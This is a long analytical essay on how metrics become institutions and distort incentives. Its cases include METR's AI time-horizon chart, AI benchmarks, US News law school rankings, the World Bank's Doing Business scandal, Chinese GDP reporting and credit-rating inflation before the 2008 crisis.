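# When one AI metric becomes an institution, and what that does to safety incentives

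## What does it mean for a metric to become an institution?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has tested other organisations' AI models since 2023. Its best-known product is a chart that plots models by their time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as the time humans need for software tasks that a model solves with 50 per cent probability. In April 2026 the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose reported that AI researchers and Wall Street investors use METR's figures to follow the technology. A caption in The Star's syndicated version, *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), called the chart an industry-wide obsession. METR lists the AI Security Institute, a British government body, among its funders. On 20 November METR published its latest capability results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,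 Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The same day, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarised MIT Technology Review's report on the new chart, including its remark that people had often misread the old one.

An institutional metric is a number that many independent parties routinely use to make decisions and that is hard for any one of them to abandon. Examples include gross domestic product and the credit scores that banks check before lending. People tend to change what they do when they know that such a number measures them. In AI, the measured parties include the companies that develop frontier models, usually called laboratories. Their staff and computing power are limited, so if a number measures what a model can do but not how safely it behaves, a laboratory has a reason to move effort from safety to capability. The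 strength of that reason depends on how the number came to matter and who can change it.

### Why people accept a common number

Things have to be made comparable before anyone can rank them. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines commensuration as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric. A family does this when it decides that a garden is worth twenty more minutes on the train. GLUE, a benchmark, did it for language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models, and GLUE reduced nine language tasks to the plain average of their scores. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) calls that average somewhat arbitrary. A point gained on one task cancels a point lost on another, whether or not a user of the model would accept the trade. Espeland and Stevens treat commensuration as a form of power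 because whoever picks the common unit also picks which differences count.

In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian Theodore Porter (1996) argues that professions adopt impersonal rules, instead of relying on expert opinion, when outsiders don't trust their judgement. A teacher whom parents suspect of favouritism, for example, might switch to a multiple-choice test.

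Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to show that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded its costs. Electricity companies disliked public power stations and railways disliked canals, so both sent people to congressional hearings to challenge the Corps's figures. A worse dispute arose inside the government, when the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California. Each calculated the benefits by its own method and their answers contradicted each other. The political fight lasted more than a decade. Uniform methods looked like the only way to avoid another one, but the engineers lost their discretion as a result. *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Florin and Porter, discusses professionals who would have made adjustments and exceptions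 if sceptical outsiders had left them alone.

Campolo finds the same pattern in the origins of machine-learning benchmarks. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, attacked speech recognition as the work of "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers", and discouraged further funding. Over the next two decades the field adopted public datasets, held-out test data and automatic scores, which gave funders evidence beyond researchers' promises. Some researchers resented being ranked at first. According to Mark Liberman, whose recollections Campolo draws on, they were soon testing themselves every time they changed a model, and found it as addictive as gambling.

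Today's laboratories are in a similar position, since they sell what they describe. That explains the demand for outside numbers, but not why one number becomes dominant and most do not. Berman and Hirschman's *The Sociology of Quantification*, a 2018 review of eight books, points out that people promptly ignore many of the numbers that others work hard to produce. A United Nations office put great effort into human rights indicators but never found users for them. A number needs people who have a use for it, and usually someone who works to recruit them.

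### What measurement does to the measured

Reactivity is the change in people's behaviour caused by being measured. Drivers slow down for a speed camera and speed up once they are past it. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder used the term to describe how American law schools responded to a magazine's rankings.

Performativity is the stronger claim that a measure or model can make the world more, or less, like its own description. A rumour that a bank is failing can bring the bank down, because depositors who believe it withdraw their money. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made this argument about finance in a 2006 book. *The Measure Is the Arena* (Voinea, 2026) summarises his view that financial models became part of market practice under particular institutional conditions, and so helped to shape the markets they described. Berman and Hirschman give a bleaker example from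 the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, in which a statistical model predicts that a prisoner from a heavily policed neighbourhood will offend again, so he stays in prison longer. The longer stay makes him more likely to reoffend, and when he does, the model looks accurate. A chart of AI progress could work similarly if investors saw a rising curve and paid for the computing that kept it rising, though it is a conjecture that METR's chart does this.

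Goodhart's law is narrower than its reputation suggests. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation by steering the money supply, and each tended to target the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart, who tells this story in *Goodhart's law* (2018), noticed that the breakdown seemed worst in the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, he proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales may predict births, but if a government restricted them, people would marry without rings and have children anyway.

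Goodhart meant the remark as a humorous throwaway line and says that it rested on limited observation. It was about a correlation, and he hedged it with the word "tend". Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version drops the hedge. It also leaves out Goodhart's point that authorities who set a target want to report that they met it, so they may go easy on those who manipulate the figure.

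The psychologist Donald Campbell came to a related conclusion from studying social programmes. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) states two "pessimistic laws". The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second law goes further than Goodhart, because the work gets worse as well as the measure. An employment office that judged staff by the number of cases they handled got hurried interviews and poor placements. In Texarkana, a school programme paid contractors according to pupils' gains in test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to questions from the final test.

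Campbell took this evidence seriously but called it "predominantly anecdotal", and he stated the laws "at least for the U.S. scene". He also noted that the American census and the cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune to distortion, and he wanted researchers to find out why. So the laws describe a pressure towards distortion, and how much damage it does seems to depend on how the number is produced and used.

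### How a proxy hardens

Those arrangements are Voinea's subject. His account follows a measure through several stages, and citation counts in science show them well.

The process starts with a value, something people care about but cannot count directly, such as good research. They settle on a construct, a more definite idea that represents the value, such as scholarly influence. Influence can't be measured directly either, so they choose a proxy, in this case how often other papers cite a work. Databases collect the citation data, and a profile page or ranking displays the result, which encourages comparison. This may matter little to scientists until hiring committees and funders attach rewards to the figure. Scientists then adapt by choosing topics, journals and collaborators with citations in mind. In the last stage, the figure becomes a routine part of forms, software and professional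 identity. By then, Voinea argues, people have stopped asking whether the metric is appropriate and ask how to improve their score.

A metric can end up being used for something far from its original purpose. The Journal Impact Factor, an average based on a journal's citations, began as an aid to librarians deciding which journals to buy. Committees later used it to judge individual scientists, and in 2013 the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment objected to this.

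In AI, the value is a model's capability, the proxy is a benchmark score, and the display is often a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score. The adaptation stage deserves the most attention because it changes construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. A test can be sound at release and misleading two years later, even if its questions stay the same. Voinea therefore wants validity checks to continue after a metric goes into use.

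Many metrics never become institutions. Voinea argues that a metric may avoid this if people use it locally for reflection, tie few rewards to it, revise it often, contest it openly or keep it subordinate to judgement. The opposite conditions speed the process up, and so does a vague construct, because the less people agree on what "capability" or "sustainability" means, the more they define it by the number. The framework is conceptual; Voinea chose three cases for their variety (benchmarks, citations and corporate responsibility ratings) and doesn't test a causal model.

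One of his conditions has some independent support. Voinea expects rival metrics to weaken the hold of any single one, though also to slow decisions, and Berman and Hirschman report that business schools, which have several rankings, can emphasize the one that suits them. The condition about frequent revision seems more doubtful, because revision may be what keeps some metrics in place. METR has revised its chart, and people still wait for the next version. Campolo describes how the field responds to saturation, when models near a benchmark's maximum score, by building a harder benchmark and then continuing to rank models as before.

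### A test, and three AI numbers

A metric is an institution when it meets four conditions: many parties who don't answer to one another use it; decisions about money, careers or legal duties depend on it; a party that stopped using it on its own would lose something; and it has an owner with the power to revise or retire it. A figure that only one engineering team checks is an ordinary statistic because it doesn't meet the first condition.

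The time horizon meets the criteria for users and ownership. An analyst who stopped using it would lose a reference point that everyone else shares, and METR can change the tasks and the method. It is harder to tell whether the time horizon meets the criterion for decisions, because investors who follow a chart may still decide on other grounds.

The Arena leaderboard ranks models by the votes of people who compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt. Laboratories, customers and journalists all consult it, and its operator sets the rules. If a laboratory withdrew its models, buyers would still read the leaderboard and find its rivals at the top, so laboratories have a reason to stay and to care about the votes.

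Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is an unusual case because it measures an input and nobody owns the metric. Researchers use it to predict how well models will perform. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and it places extra duties on the developers of such models. The European Commission can change that threshold, but a company that sells in Europe cannot opt out of it. Of the three cases, training compute therefore most clearly meets the criteria of affecting decisions and being hard to abandon.

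### What such numbers are good for

Voinea credits standard benchmarks with letting researchers compare results across laboratories, lowering the cost of evaluation and making cumulative progress easier to see. The statistician David Donoho, whom Campolo quotes, goes further, arguing that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied shared tasks and automatic scoring. This could partly be a selection effect, since fields where answers are easy to score may also be fields where progress is easy to make. Still, a community that agrees on a test can stop arguing about first principles for a while and work on improving something.

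Numbers also give outsiders a way to challenge the powerful. The railways and electricity companies won few of their disputes with the Corps of Engineers, but they could make it explain its sampling methods, traffic forecasts and assumptions about interest rates. An engineer's intuition would have been much harder to question. A flawed number may also be better than the practice it replaces. Berman and Hirschman report that New Jersey's jail population fell by roughly 20 per cent in the first six months after the state replaced bail hearings with risk assessments based on an algorithm. They think even a biased algorithm looked like an improvement there, given how badly the bail system already treated poor defendants.

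Accountability of this kind depends on published rules, which the people under scrutiny can also read. The US Congressional Budget Office estimates what a bill will cost over ten years. Berman and Hirschman retell the political scientist Robert Saldin's account of how legislators added a long-term care programme to the 2010 health reform to improve its score. Members would pay premiums from the first day but could claim nothing for five years, so the programme appeared to make money within the ten-year window. Over forty years it would have cost $2 trillion, and the government never put it into effect. Secret scoring rules would have made this trick harder. But the score was meant to push legislators towards bills the country could afford, and secret rules would have defeated that purpose because legislators wouldn't have known what standard to meet.

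## What did university rankings and economic indicators do to those they measured?

US News & World Report, an American magazine, publishes the formula behind its law school rankings, so a dean can work out how a decision will affect the school's position. The magazine first ranked law schools in 1987 and has ranked them every year since 1990. For much of that time, 40 per cent of a school's score came from surveys of academics, lawyers and judges about its reputation. Most of the rest depended on students' test scores and grades, graduates' jobs and the school's spending.

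Espeland and Sauder began their study while many law school staff still remembered working without annual rankings. Their main interviews, with administrators and faculty, averaged 45 minutes. They also spoke briefly to 93 prospective students and 17 admissions staff, and interviewed 30 business school administrators for comparison. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), a conversation about the work, Espeland recalls that some people called the project fantastic and then refused to let the pair study their own school.

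Their 2007 paper, *Rankings and Reactivity*, explains the schools' behaviour by two mechanisms, self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration. A self-fulfilling prophecy can start when chance puts one of two equally good schools a few places above the other. Strong applicants choose the higher one, which raises its average test score and so its score in the next ranking. The academics who fill in the reputation survey know little about most other schools, and some go by last year's ranking. After a few years the school really does have better students and a better reputation. *Do Rankings Matter*, a 2006 study of American law schools between 1996 and 2003, found that rank affected students' decisions and schools' admissions. For some schools, small and statistically random differences set off changes in the student body that then affected their future rank.

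US News ranked all law schools by one formula, which hurt those with unusual aims, such as training lawyers for public service or admitting people the profession had kept out. Espeland says these schools lost points for achieving their aims. The single scale also made each school's position depend on other schools' choices, so a school lost places when a rival's tactics worked, even if its dean thought those tactics were wrong.

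Schools moved money, redefined jobs and gamed the numbers. They spent more on scholarships for applicants with high test scores, which left less for students in need. They also spent more on brochures for the people who answered the reputation survey. Careers staff spent more of their time tracing graduates to ask whether they had found work. Sauder says associate deans knew colleagues who had lost their jobs because their numbers were too low, and that people who were good at managing numbers were taking over these positions.

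Schools exploited details of the formula. Many expanded their intake of second-year transfers, because transfer students' grades and test scores didn't count. Some encouraged faculty to take leave in the spring, because the magazine counted teachers in the autumn. In 2011 two law schools, Villanova and Illinois, acknowledged reporting false admissions data.

Much of this improved schools only on paper, but the rankings did help applicants. Before them, students with lawyers in the family could learn the informal hierarchy of law schools at home, and most others could not. Espeland describes a strange reversal of power in which deans now had to worry about the choices of applicants, who were among the least powerful people in the system. The information was cruder than it looked, though. Sauder would tell readers that a change of one place means nothing and a change of ten may mean something.

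### Columbia's figures and Yale's withdrawal

US News also ranks whole universities, and in its 2022 edition Columbia University tied for second place. In February 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, checked the figures behind that rank against Columbia's public records. The university had reported that 82.5 per cent of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, but Thaddeus put the share between about 63 and 67 per cent. Columbia had also reported spending more on teaching than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Thaddeus concluded that Columbia's figure probably included the cost of treating hospital patients.

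In September Columbia conceded that it had relied on outdated or incorrect methods. Its new figure for small classes was 57 per cent, lower than Thaddeus's estimate, and US News moved the university to 18th. In 2025 Columbia agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by students. Teaching there is very unlikely to have got much worse between the two lists, so most of the 16-place fall came from changes in reporting.

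Yale Law School had come first every year since the annual law rankings began, but on 16 November 2022 it announced that it would stop sending data to the magazine. Its dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the formula treated graduates on fellowships funded by their school, many of them in public-interest work, almost as if they were unemployed. She also said it pushed schools to give scholarship money to applicants with high test scores. Harvard withdrew the same day, and dozens of schools followed.

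US News ranked them anyway, using the data on admissions, employment and bar examination results that the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, already makes them publish. But it changed the formula for the May 2023 list. Reputation surveys now counted for 25 per cent of the score instead of 40, and employment for 33 per cent instead of 14. US News gave full credit for school-funded fellowships and dropped spending per student. These changes answered several of Gerken's complaints, and a formula based on public data is harder to cheat. Yale still shared first place, with Stanford. Schools still had a formula to optimise, but it gave more weight to whether graduates found jobs and passed the bar.

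Before the boycott, Espeland had explained that earlier resistance failed because deans could not control who applied to law school or how applicants chose. The withdrawals didn't change that, since applicants could still read the magazine after a school stopped filling in its forms.

### Governments that wanted to rise

The World Bank, which lends to governments and advises them, had its own ranking, Doing Business. It measured how much time and money a firm needed to meet regulatory requirements, such as registering or getting a construction permit. The Bank published the first data in 2002 and a full ranking of countries in 2006. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, coverage grew from 133 countries to 190, and other well-known indexes incorporated the data.

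The Bank chose a single rank deliberately. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) quotes a 2005 Bank staff paper's observation that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". Many governments did want to win. In 2012 Vladimir Putin set Russia the goal of climbing from 120th to 20th by 2018. More than 50 states had committees that used the indicators to plan reforms.

Doshi and colleagues found that between 2007 and 2014, countries with such committees made 2.7 relevant reforms a year, while the others made 1.2. Countries with committees rose 11 places on average, while the rest fell 13. They also gained roughly 1.03 places per reform, compared with 0.55 for the rest, which suggests that they picked reforms for their effect on the rank. The two groups looked similar in income, growth and initial rank, but governments that set up committees may still have been keener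 to reform.

A further test checked whether four measures of how hard it was to start a business changed when the full ranking appeared in 2006. Only two departed from their earlier trends. Official costs were about 5 per cent below trend and the number of procedures about 2 per cent below, and neither result reaches the usual 5 per cent level of statistical significance. The Bank had introduced its ratings gradually, which would make any sudden change harder to detect. Even so, the test gives much weaker support than the politicians' speeches do.

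Politicians cared about their country's Doing Business rank partly because they thought investors did. Doshi and colleagues tested whether the rank affected investors by asking 150 American investment professionals about an unnamed emerging economy with India's growth, inflation, unemployment and income. Some saw no rank, some saw a rank of 30 and others a rank of 130. On a seven-point scale, the group that saw 30 was about 1.1 points more willing to recommend investing than the group that saw 130. It was not measurably more willing than the group that saw no rank, so the effect came mainly from the bad rank. This makes a government's fear of a bad rank look reasonable, but real investors have far more information, and the experiment doesn't show that a better rank brings in money.

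India's government acted on that fear. Narendra Modi, who became prime minister in 2014, promised to raise the country from 130th to 50th and later to 30th. A government department drew up 46 proposals that followed the Bank's indicators almost item by item. The government cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one and ranked Indian states on a 98-point plan. India later rose 30 places in one year. Modi's opponent Rahul Gandhi said the government should ask Indians, rather than foreigners, whether business had become easier.

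The index mostly recorded what the law required. Doshi and colleagues describe a study that compared its figures with the Bank's own surveys of firms. In some countries with poor scores for construction permits, firms got their permits faster than firms in countries with better scores. Many other categories showed the same mismatch. A one-day registration rule is a real change in the law and may well benefit entrepreneurs, but how much it changes their experience depends on the officials who apply it. Doshi and colleagues compare the reforms to teaching to the test and leave open whether the reforms were good.

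### How the Bank altered its own ranking

Paul Romer, then the World Bank's chief economist, told the Wall Street Journal in January 2018 that the Bank had manipulated its Doing Business rankings to hurt Chile's socialist government. He soon retracted the charge. Sandefur and Wadhwa wrote in *Chart of the Week #3* that the conspiracy theory probably wasn't credible, but that the Doing Business numbers weren't either. By then the Bank had published altered data about another country.

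The details come from *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a report by lawyers at WilmerHale, a firm the Bank hired. The lawyers collected about five million documents, read the 80,000 most likely to matter and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

In the finished draft of the 2018 report, China fell from 78th to 85th. Its score had improved, but countries near it had improved more. Chinese officials had complained about their rank for months, and the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. Aides to Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president, asked the team to calculate where China would rank if Hong Kong's data were included. It would have ranked 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons and asked for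 other options.

The team's leaders then searched for data points that were open to argument and that they could change without affecting other countries. One was a Chinese law on secured lending, about which experts disagreed. The team had given China only partial credit for it and now gave more. Three changes of this kind put China back at 78th. Each could pass as a judgement call, but the team had chosen the rank before making them.

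Machen and colleagues concluded that pressure from Georgieva and from Kim's aides led to the changes, but found no evidence that Kim had directly ordered them. Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings. In October 2021, the Fund's board reviewed the matter and declared its full confidence in her.

For the 2020 report, Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business, told staff to find a way to move Jordan off the top of the list of most improved countries. A team member went to Jordan and reported that its data was correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Djankov said the idea came from two regional officials, who denied it. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects that the index measured. This comes close to an issuer-pays arrangement, in which the party being rated pays the rater, and most of the employees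 interviewed raised the conflict of interest. Djankov also distrusted Azerbaijan's government and had the team remove three reforms that it had credited to the country. Azerbaijan would have been among the ten most improved countries with the correct data, according to BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*.

Staff went along with this mainly because they feared for their jobs. They also had little to cite when they disagreed. Djankov changed the method for one indicator weeks before publication. Employees told the investigators that this broke Bank policy, but none could produce a written rule.

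The Bank first tried to repair the index. In December 2020 the World Bank (2020) published corrections and an internal audit, and said the 2021 edition would follow in the coming months. That edition never appeared, and on 16 September 2021 the World Bank (2021) released the lawyers' findings and discontinued the report.

### The successor

The Bank's replacement, Business Ready or B-READY, covered 50 economies in 2024 and 101 in 2025. The World Bank's *B-READY 2024 report* scores economies on three pillars (regulation, public services and how efficiently firms can operate in practice) and sorts them into groups, with no overall rank. The World Bank's *General Methodology* explains that experts supply the information on regulation and public services, while firms answer the questions about practice. The Bank also publishes a methodology handbook for each edition, which gives staff the written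 rules they previously lacked.

The survey of firms addresses the old index's worst weakness as a measure. Macedonia2025's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025* reports that, in the 2025 edition, the average score for efficiency in practice was 10 per cent lower than the score for regulation. The two scores measure different things, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it fits the earlier evidence that laws can improve faster than the experience of firms. The new design also makes cosmetic reform less rewarding, because it is harder for a government to change what thousands of firms tell a surveyor than to shorten a legal deadline.

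### Growth figures and the officials who reported them

Economic growth has been a target for much longer. In 1934 the economist Simon Kuznets gave the US Senate estimates showing that national income had roughly halved since 1929. He warned that a definite figure often misleadingly suggests that the thing measured is simple and precise. National income left out unpaid housework and how hard or unpleasant people's work was, so he concluded that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". Governments later adopted gross domestic product (GDP), a related measure of everything produced inside a country, and many treated its growth as success in itself.

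China's Communist Party went further and tied officials' careers to economic growth. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005), in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, studied provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that those with faster growth were more likely to be promoted. But Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, found no sign that growth helped officials rise within the Central Committee, where connections mattered more. Still, local officials had reason to think growth might count, and the statistics offices that calculated local GDP answered to them.

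Economists look for false growth figures by comparing GDP with measures that should move with it but that officials have less reason to alter. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that GDP figures in Liaoning, the province he then ran, were "man-made". He preferred to watch electricity use, rail freight and bank loans. Jeremy Wallace (2016), in *Juking the Stats?*, compared provinces' reported growth with their electricity consumption. A gap proves little on its own, because an economy that shifts from steel to services needs less power. But Wallace found that the gap widened in years when provincial leaders changed, and there is no reason to expect shifts to services to coincide with those years.

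*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, by Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song (2019), used tax records to estimate that official figures overstated national growth by nearly two percentage points a year. The provinces' figures added up to more than the national total, and the national statistics bureau had for years adjusted them downwards. After 2008 the local exaggeration grew, but the adjustment didn't keep up. Liaoning's governor said in 2017 that local governments there had faked fiscal data from 2011 to 2014, and in 2018 Inner Mongolia admitted that about 40 per cent of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist.

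Even so, most of China's growth was real. Official growth averaged about 8 per cent in those years, so the corrected rate would still be around 6 per cent, which is very fast. Officials who wanted promotion inflated their reports, but they also built roads and courted factories. Kuznets's warning applies to the real growth too, because GDP includes a factory's output but doesn't subtract the damage from its smoke.

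In 2013 the Party told its personnel departments to stop judging officials by GDP growth alone. Starting with the 2019 figures, the national bureau took over calculating provincial GDP, so local offices no longer produced the number by which their superiors judged them.

### Why one ranking closed

The Bank closed Doing Business while US News carried on, even though corrected figures moved China down seven places and Columbia sixteen. Who had falsified the data mattered more than the size of the error. Columbia had misled US News, which could correct the rank and present itself as the victim. The Bank's own managers had altered the Doing Business data, so a correction from them could not restore much trust.

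The owners also had different interests. US News is known largely for its rankings, and its readers are applicants who still have to choose a school. Doing Business was one of many World Bank reports, and it now put the Bank's wider reputation for research at risk. The countries it ranked were also the Bank's shareholders and sometimes its paying clients. Better procedures would have helped, but the next team would have faced the same pressure. Chinese GDP had a similar flaw, because the people who gained from the number controlled it. But no government can run a budget or manage its debt without some estimate of output, so Beijing kept the number and changed who calculated it. Three cases are too few to be sure, but in all of them the metric's survival seems to have depended less on how badly it had misled people than on whether its owner could do without it.

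B-READY has no overall rank, but users can make one by averaging its published scores. A Rwandan newspaper covered the 2025 edition under the headline *Rwanda takes top spot in Africa's 2025 business rankings*. In January 2026, the head of the Philippine agency for cutting red tape welcomed the country's rank of 53rd out of 101 (The Manila Times, *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report*, 2026).

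## What do credit ratings and LIBOR show about who pays for a number and who relies on it?

The World Bank sold advice to some of the countries it ranked, but it didn't depend on the fees. Credit rating agencies get most of their income from the borrowers they rate. A credit rating is a grade that expresses an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. On the scale used by Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the two largest agencies, AAA is the top grade, BBB- is the lowest that counts as investment grade, and D means default. A poor grade makes borrowing more expensive. When S&P and its main rival, Moody's, downgraded $1.1 billion of Chrysler's debt in 1991, the company's annual interest bill rose by $38 million.

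### How a rating became a licence

John Moody began grading railway bonds in 1909 and sold the grades to investors, who went on paying for ratings for about sixty years. Around 1970 the rating agencies began charging issuers instead, the companies and public bodies that sell bonds. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share one subscription, and the collapse of the Penn Central railway in 1970 had left issuers keen to reassure nervous lenders. Charging issuers also made economic sense because investors won't pay for a public grade they can get free.

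By then American regulators had relied on ratings for four decades. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Partnoy, 1999) traces this reliance to 1930, when the Federal Reserve Banks, the regional arms of the American central bank, began using bond ratings to examine their member banks' portfolios. The first formal rule came in 1931, when the official who supervised national banks let them carry bonds rated BBB or better at cost but made them write down part of the value of anything lower. A 1936 ruling barred banks from buying speculative bonds, as defined by "recognized rating manuals." This excluded more than 1,000 of roughly 2,000 listed bonds. The Missouri Bankers Association protested that nothing in the agencies' record justified such power. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, began to designate the agencies whose ratings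 counted. By the end of 2000 only Moody's, S&P and Fitch had that status, as the economist Lawrence White told a Senate committee in 2009.

Partnoy explains the effect with an imaginary company that grades meat. Shoppers pay attention to its grades only while they are accurate, so the company has to be careful. Then the government rules that people may buy only meat with a Grade A seal from an approved grader. Sellers now need the seal whether or not shoppers believe it, so the company is selling what Partnoy calls a regulatory licence. It can pass meat full of fat and filler and keep its income as long as the government keeps it on the approved list.

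Ratings became more important in the 1930s and again from the mid-1970s, although Partnoy thinks they were becoming less informative in both periods. The timing fits the theory, but bond markets also grew and became more international after the 1970s, which alone would have raised demand for ratings. Ratings can still be informative under the theory. Partnoy cites a study of American corporate bonds from 1900 to 1943 in which 10 per cent of bonds with Moody's top grade defaulted, against more than 40 per cent of those just below investment grade. The theory predicts that issuers would keep buying ratings even if that gap shrank.

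### Shopping for a good grade

An issuer usually pays a credit rating agency only if the rating is published, so it can ask several agencies for ratings and use the one it likes best. This practice, called ratings shopping, can produce misleading ratings even if every agency is honest.

Suppose a bond has a 5 per cent chance of default. Each agency's estimate is equally likely to be 3, 5 or 7 per cent, so the agencies are right on average. The issuer sees all the estimates and publishes only the lowest.

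| Agencies consulted | Average published estimate | Chance of publishing 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 4.1 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 3 | 3.7 per cent | 70 per cent |

A pension fund that can only buy bonds with an estimated risk below 4 per cent should never buy this bond. But an issuer that can choose among three agencies gets an estimate below that limit most of the time.

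Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but the big inflation of ratings came in the 2000s. In a 2009 model, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp attribute the later inflation to the growing complexity of the securities being rated. Agencies nearly agree about a simple bond, so the issuer gains little by hiding a rating and may as well publish them all to reassure investors. Agencies disagree more about a complicated security, so the best rating is more flattering. In the example above, if the possible estimates widened to 1, 5 and 9 per cent, the average published figure with two agencies would fall from 4.1 to 3.2 per cent.

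The agencies in this model rate honestly, and all the bias comes from issuers choosing which ratings to publish. The result therefore depends on investors not asking about the unpublished ratings. If they did ask, a single good rating would look suspicious, and issuers would gain much less from shopping for ratings. But outsiders couldn't easily check. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, said in 2008 that the market didn't know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

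Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, let the agencies lie as well. In their model half of all investments are good and never default, while a bad one defaults with probability *p*. An agency's analysis identifies the type correctly with probability *e*. An agency that thinks an investment is bad but calls it good collects a fee, *f*. If the investment is bad and defaults, which happens with probability *e* × *p*, investors discover the lie and the agency loses its future business, worth *R*. Lying therefore pays when

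*f* > *e* × *p* × *R*.

If the agency's analysis is right 80 per cent of the time, bad investments default a quarter of the time and the agency's future business is worth $10 million, the expected cost of lying is $2 million. In a boom, when perhaps only a tenth of bad investments default, that cost drops to $800,000. The fee an issuer will pay depends on how many investors take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues suggest pension fund managers as an example, because their pay may depend little on how the investments turn out. They add that rules requiring managers to buy highly rated assets encourage the same trust.

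Competition between agencies doesn't fix this. A second agency gives investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a good grade. Under a broad range of assumptions in Bolton and colleagues' model, the second effect is larger, so the market works better with one agency than with two. This happens because issuers can shop for ratings, not because competition makes agencies more dishonest, since a monopolist can earn more from an inflated rating than either of two competitors can. The model also assumes that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, which they call "somewhat extreme". Real agencies can claim they made an honest mistake, so reputation probably restrains them less than the model implies.

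### What happened to the triple-A mortgage securities

These incentives had plenty of room to influence the ratings of mortgage securities. A bank would pool thousands of home loans and sell claims on the repayments in slices called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first, so the top ones looked safe even when many of the borrowers were likely to default. Agencies gave AAA ratings to between 80 and 95 per cent of a typical deal built from risky loans. The lower tranches were harder to sell, so banks repackaged them into collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, which had AAA tranches of their own. This protection depended on the loans not failing together, but they failed together when house prices fell across the United States.

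The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of those it had rated AAA in 2006. According to a Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 collateralised debt obligations on one day in January 2008. Some investors could not keep assets that had lost investment grade, so the downgrades forced sales, and prices fell further.

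Comparing an agency's ratings with the output of its own model gives better evidence of inflated ratings than failure on this scale does, because plenty of people with no fees at stake also misjudged the housing market. Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* makes this comparison for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The AAA tranches were on average 12.1 per cent larger than the model implied. CDOs for which the model allowed only a small AAA tranche got the biggest upward adjustments, and likely explanations, such as the quality of the manager, explained little of the pattern. The version published in 2012 reports that CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. If the analysts had been adding sound judgement that the model lacked, those CDOs should have held up at least as well as the others.

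*Rating Shopping or Catering?*, which the same pair wrote with Jordan Nickerson, found that tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a single rating, even though investors had paid extra for the second one. If issuers had simply been shopping, meaning they picked the more generous of two honest agencies, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer. The agencies also adjusted their own results upward when the rival used more lenient assumptions. That looks like catering, in which an agency gives the customer the grade it wants.

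### Does reputation work in ordinary bonds?

Fitch's growth let researchers study competition outside mortgage securities. Fitch was a distant third until mergers around 2000 made it a serious rival, and it gained share faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used those differences to study how competition affected the corporate ratings of Moody's and S&P. Where Fitch grew, the older agencies' ratings rose, matched the market's pricing of risk less closely and predicted default less well. Healthier companies could explain the higher ratings, but it is much harder to explain the fall in accuracy that way.

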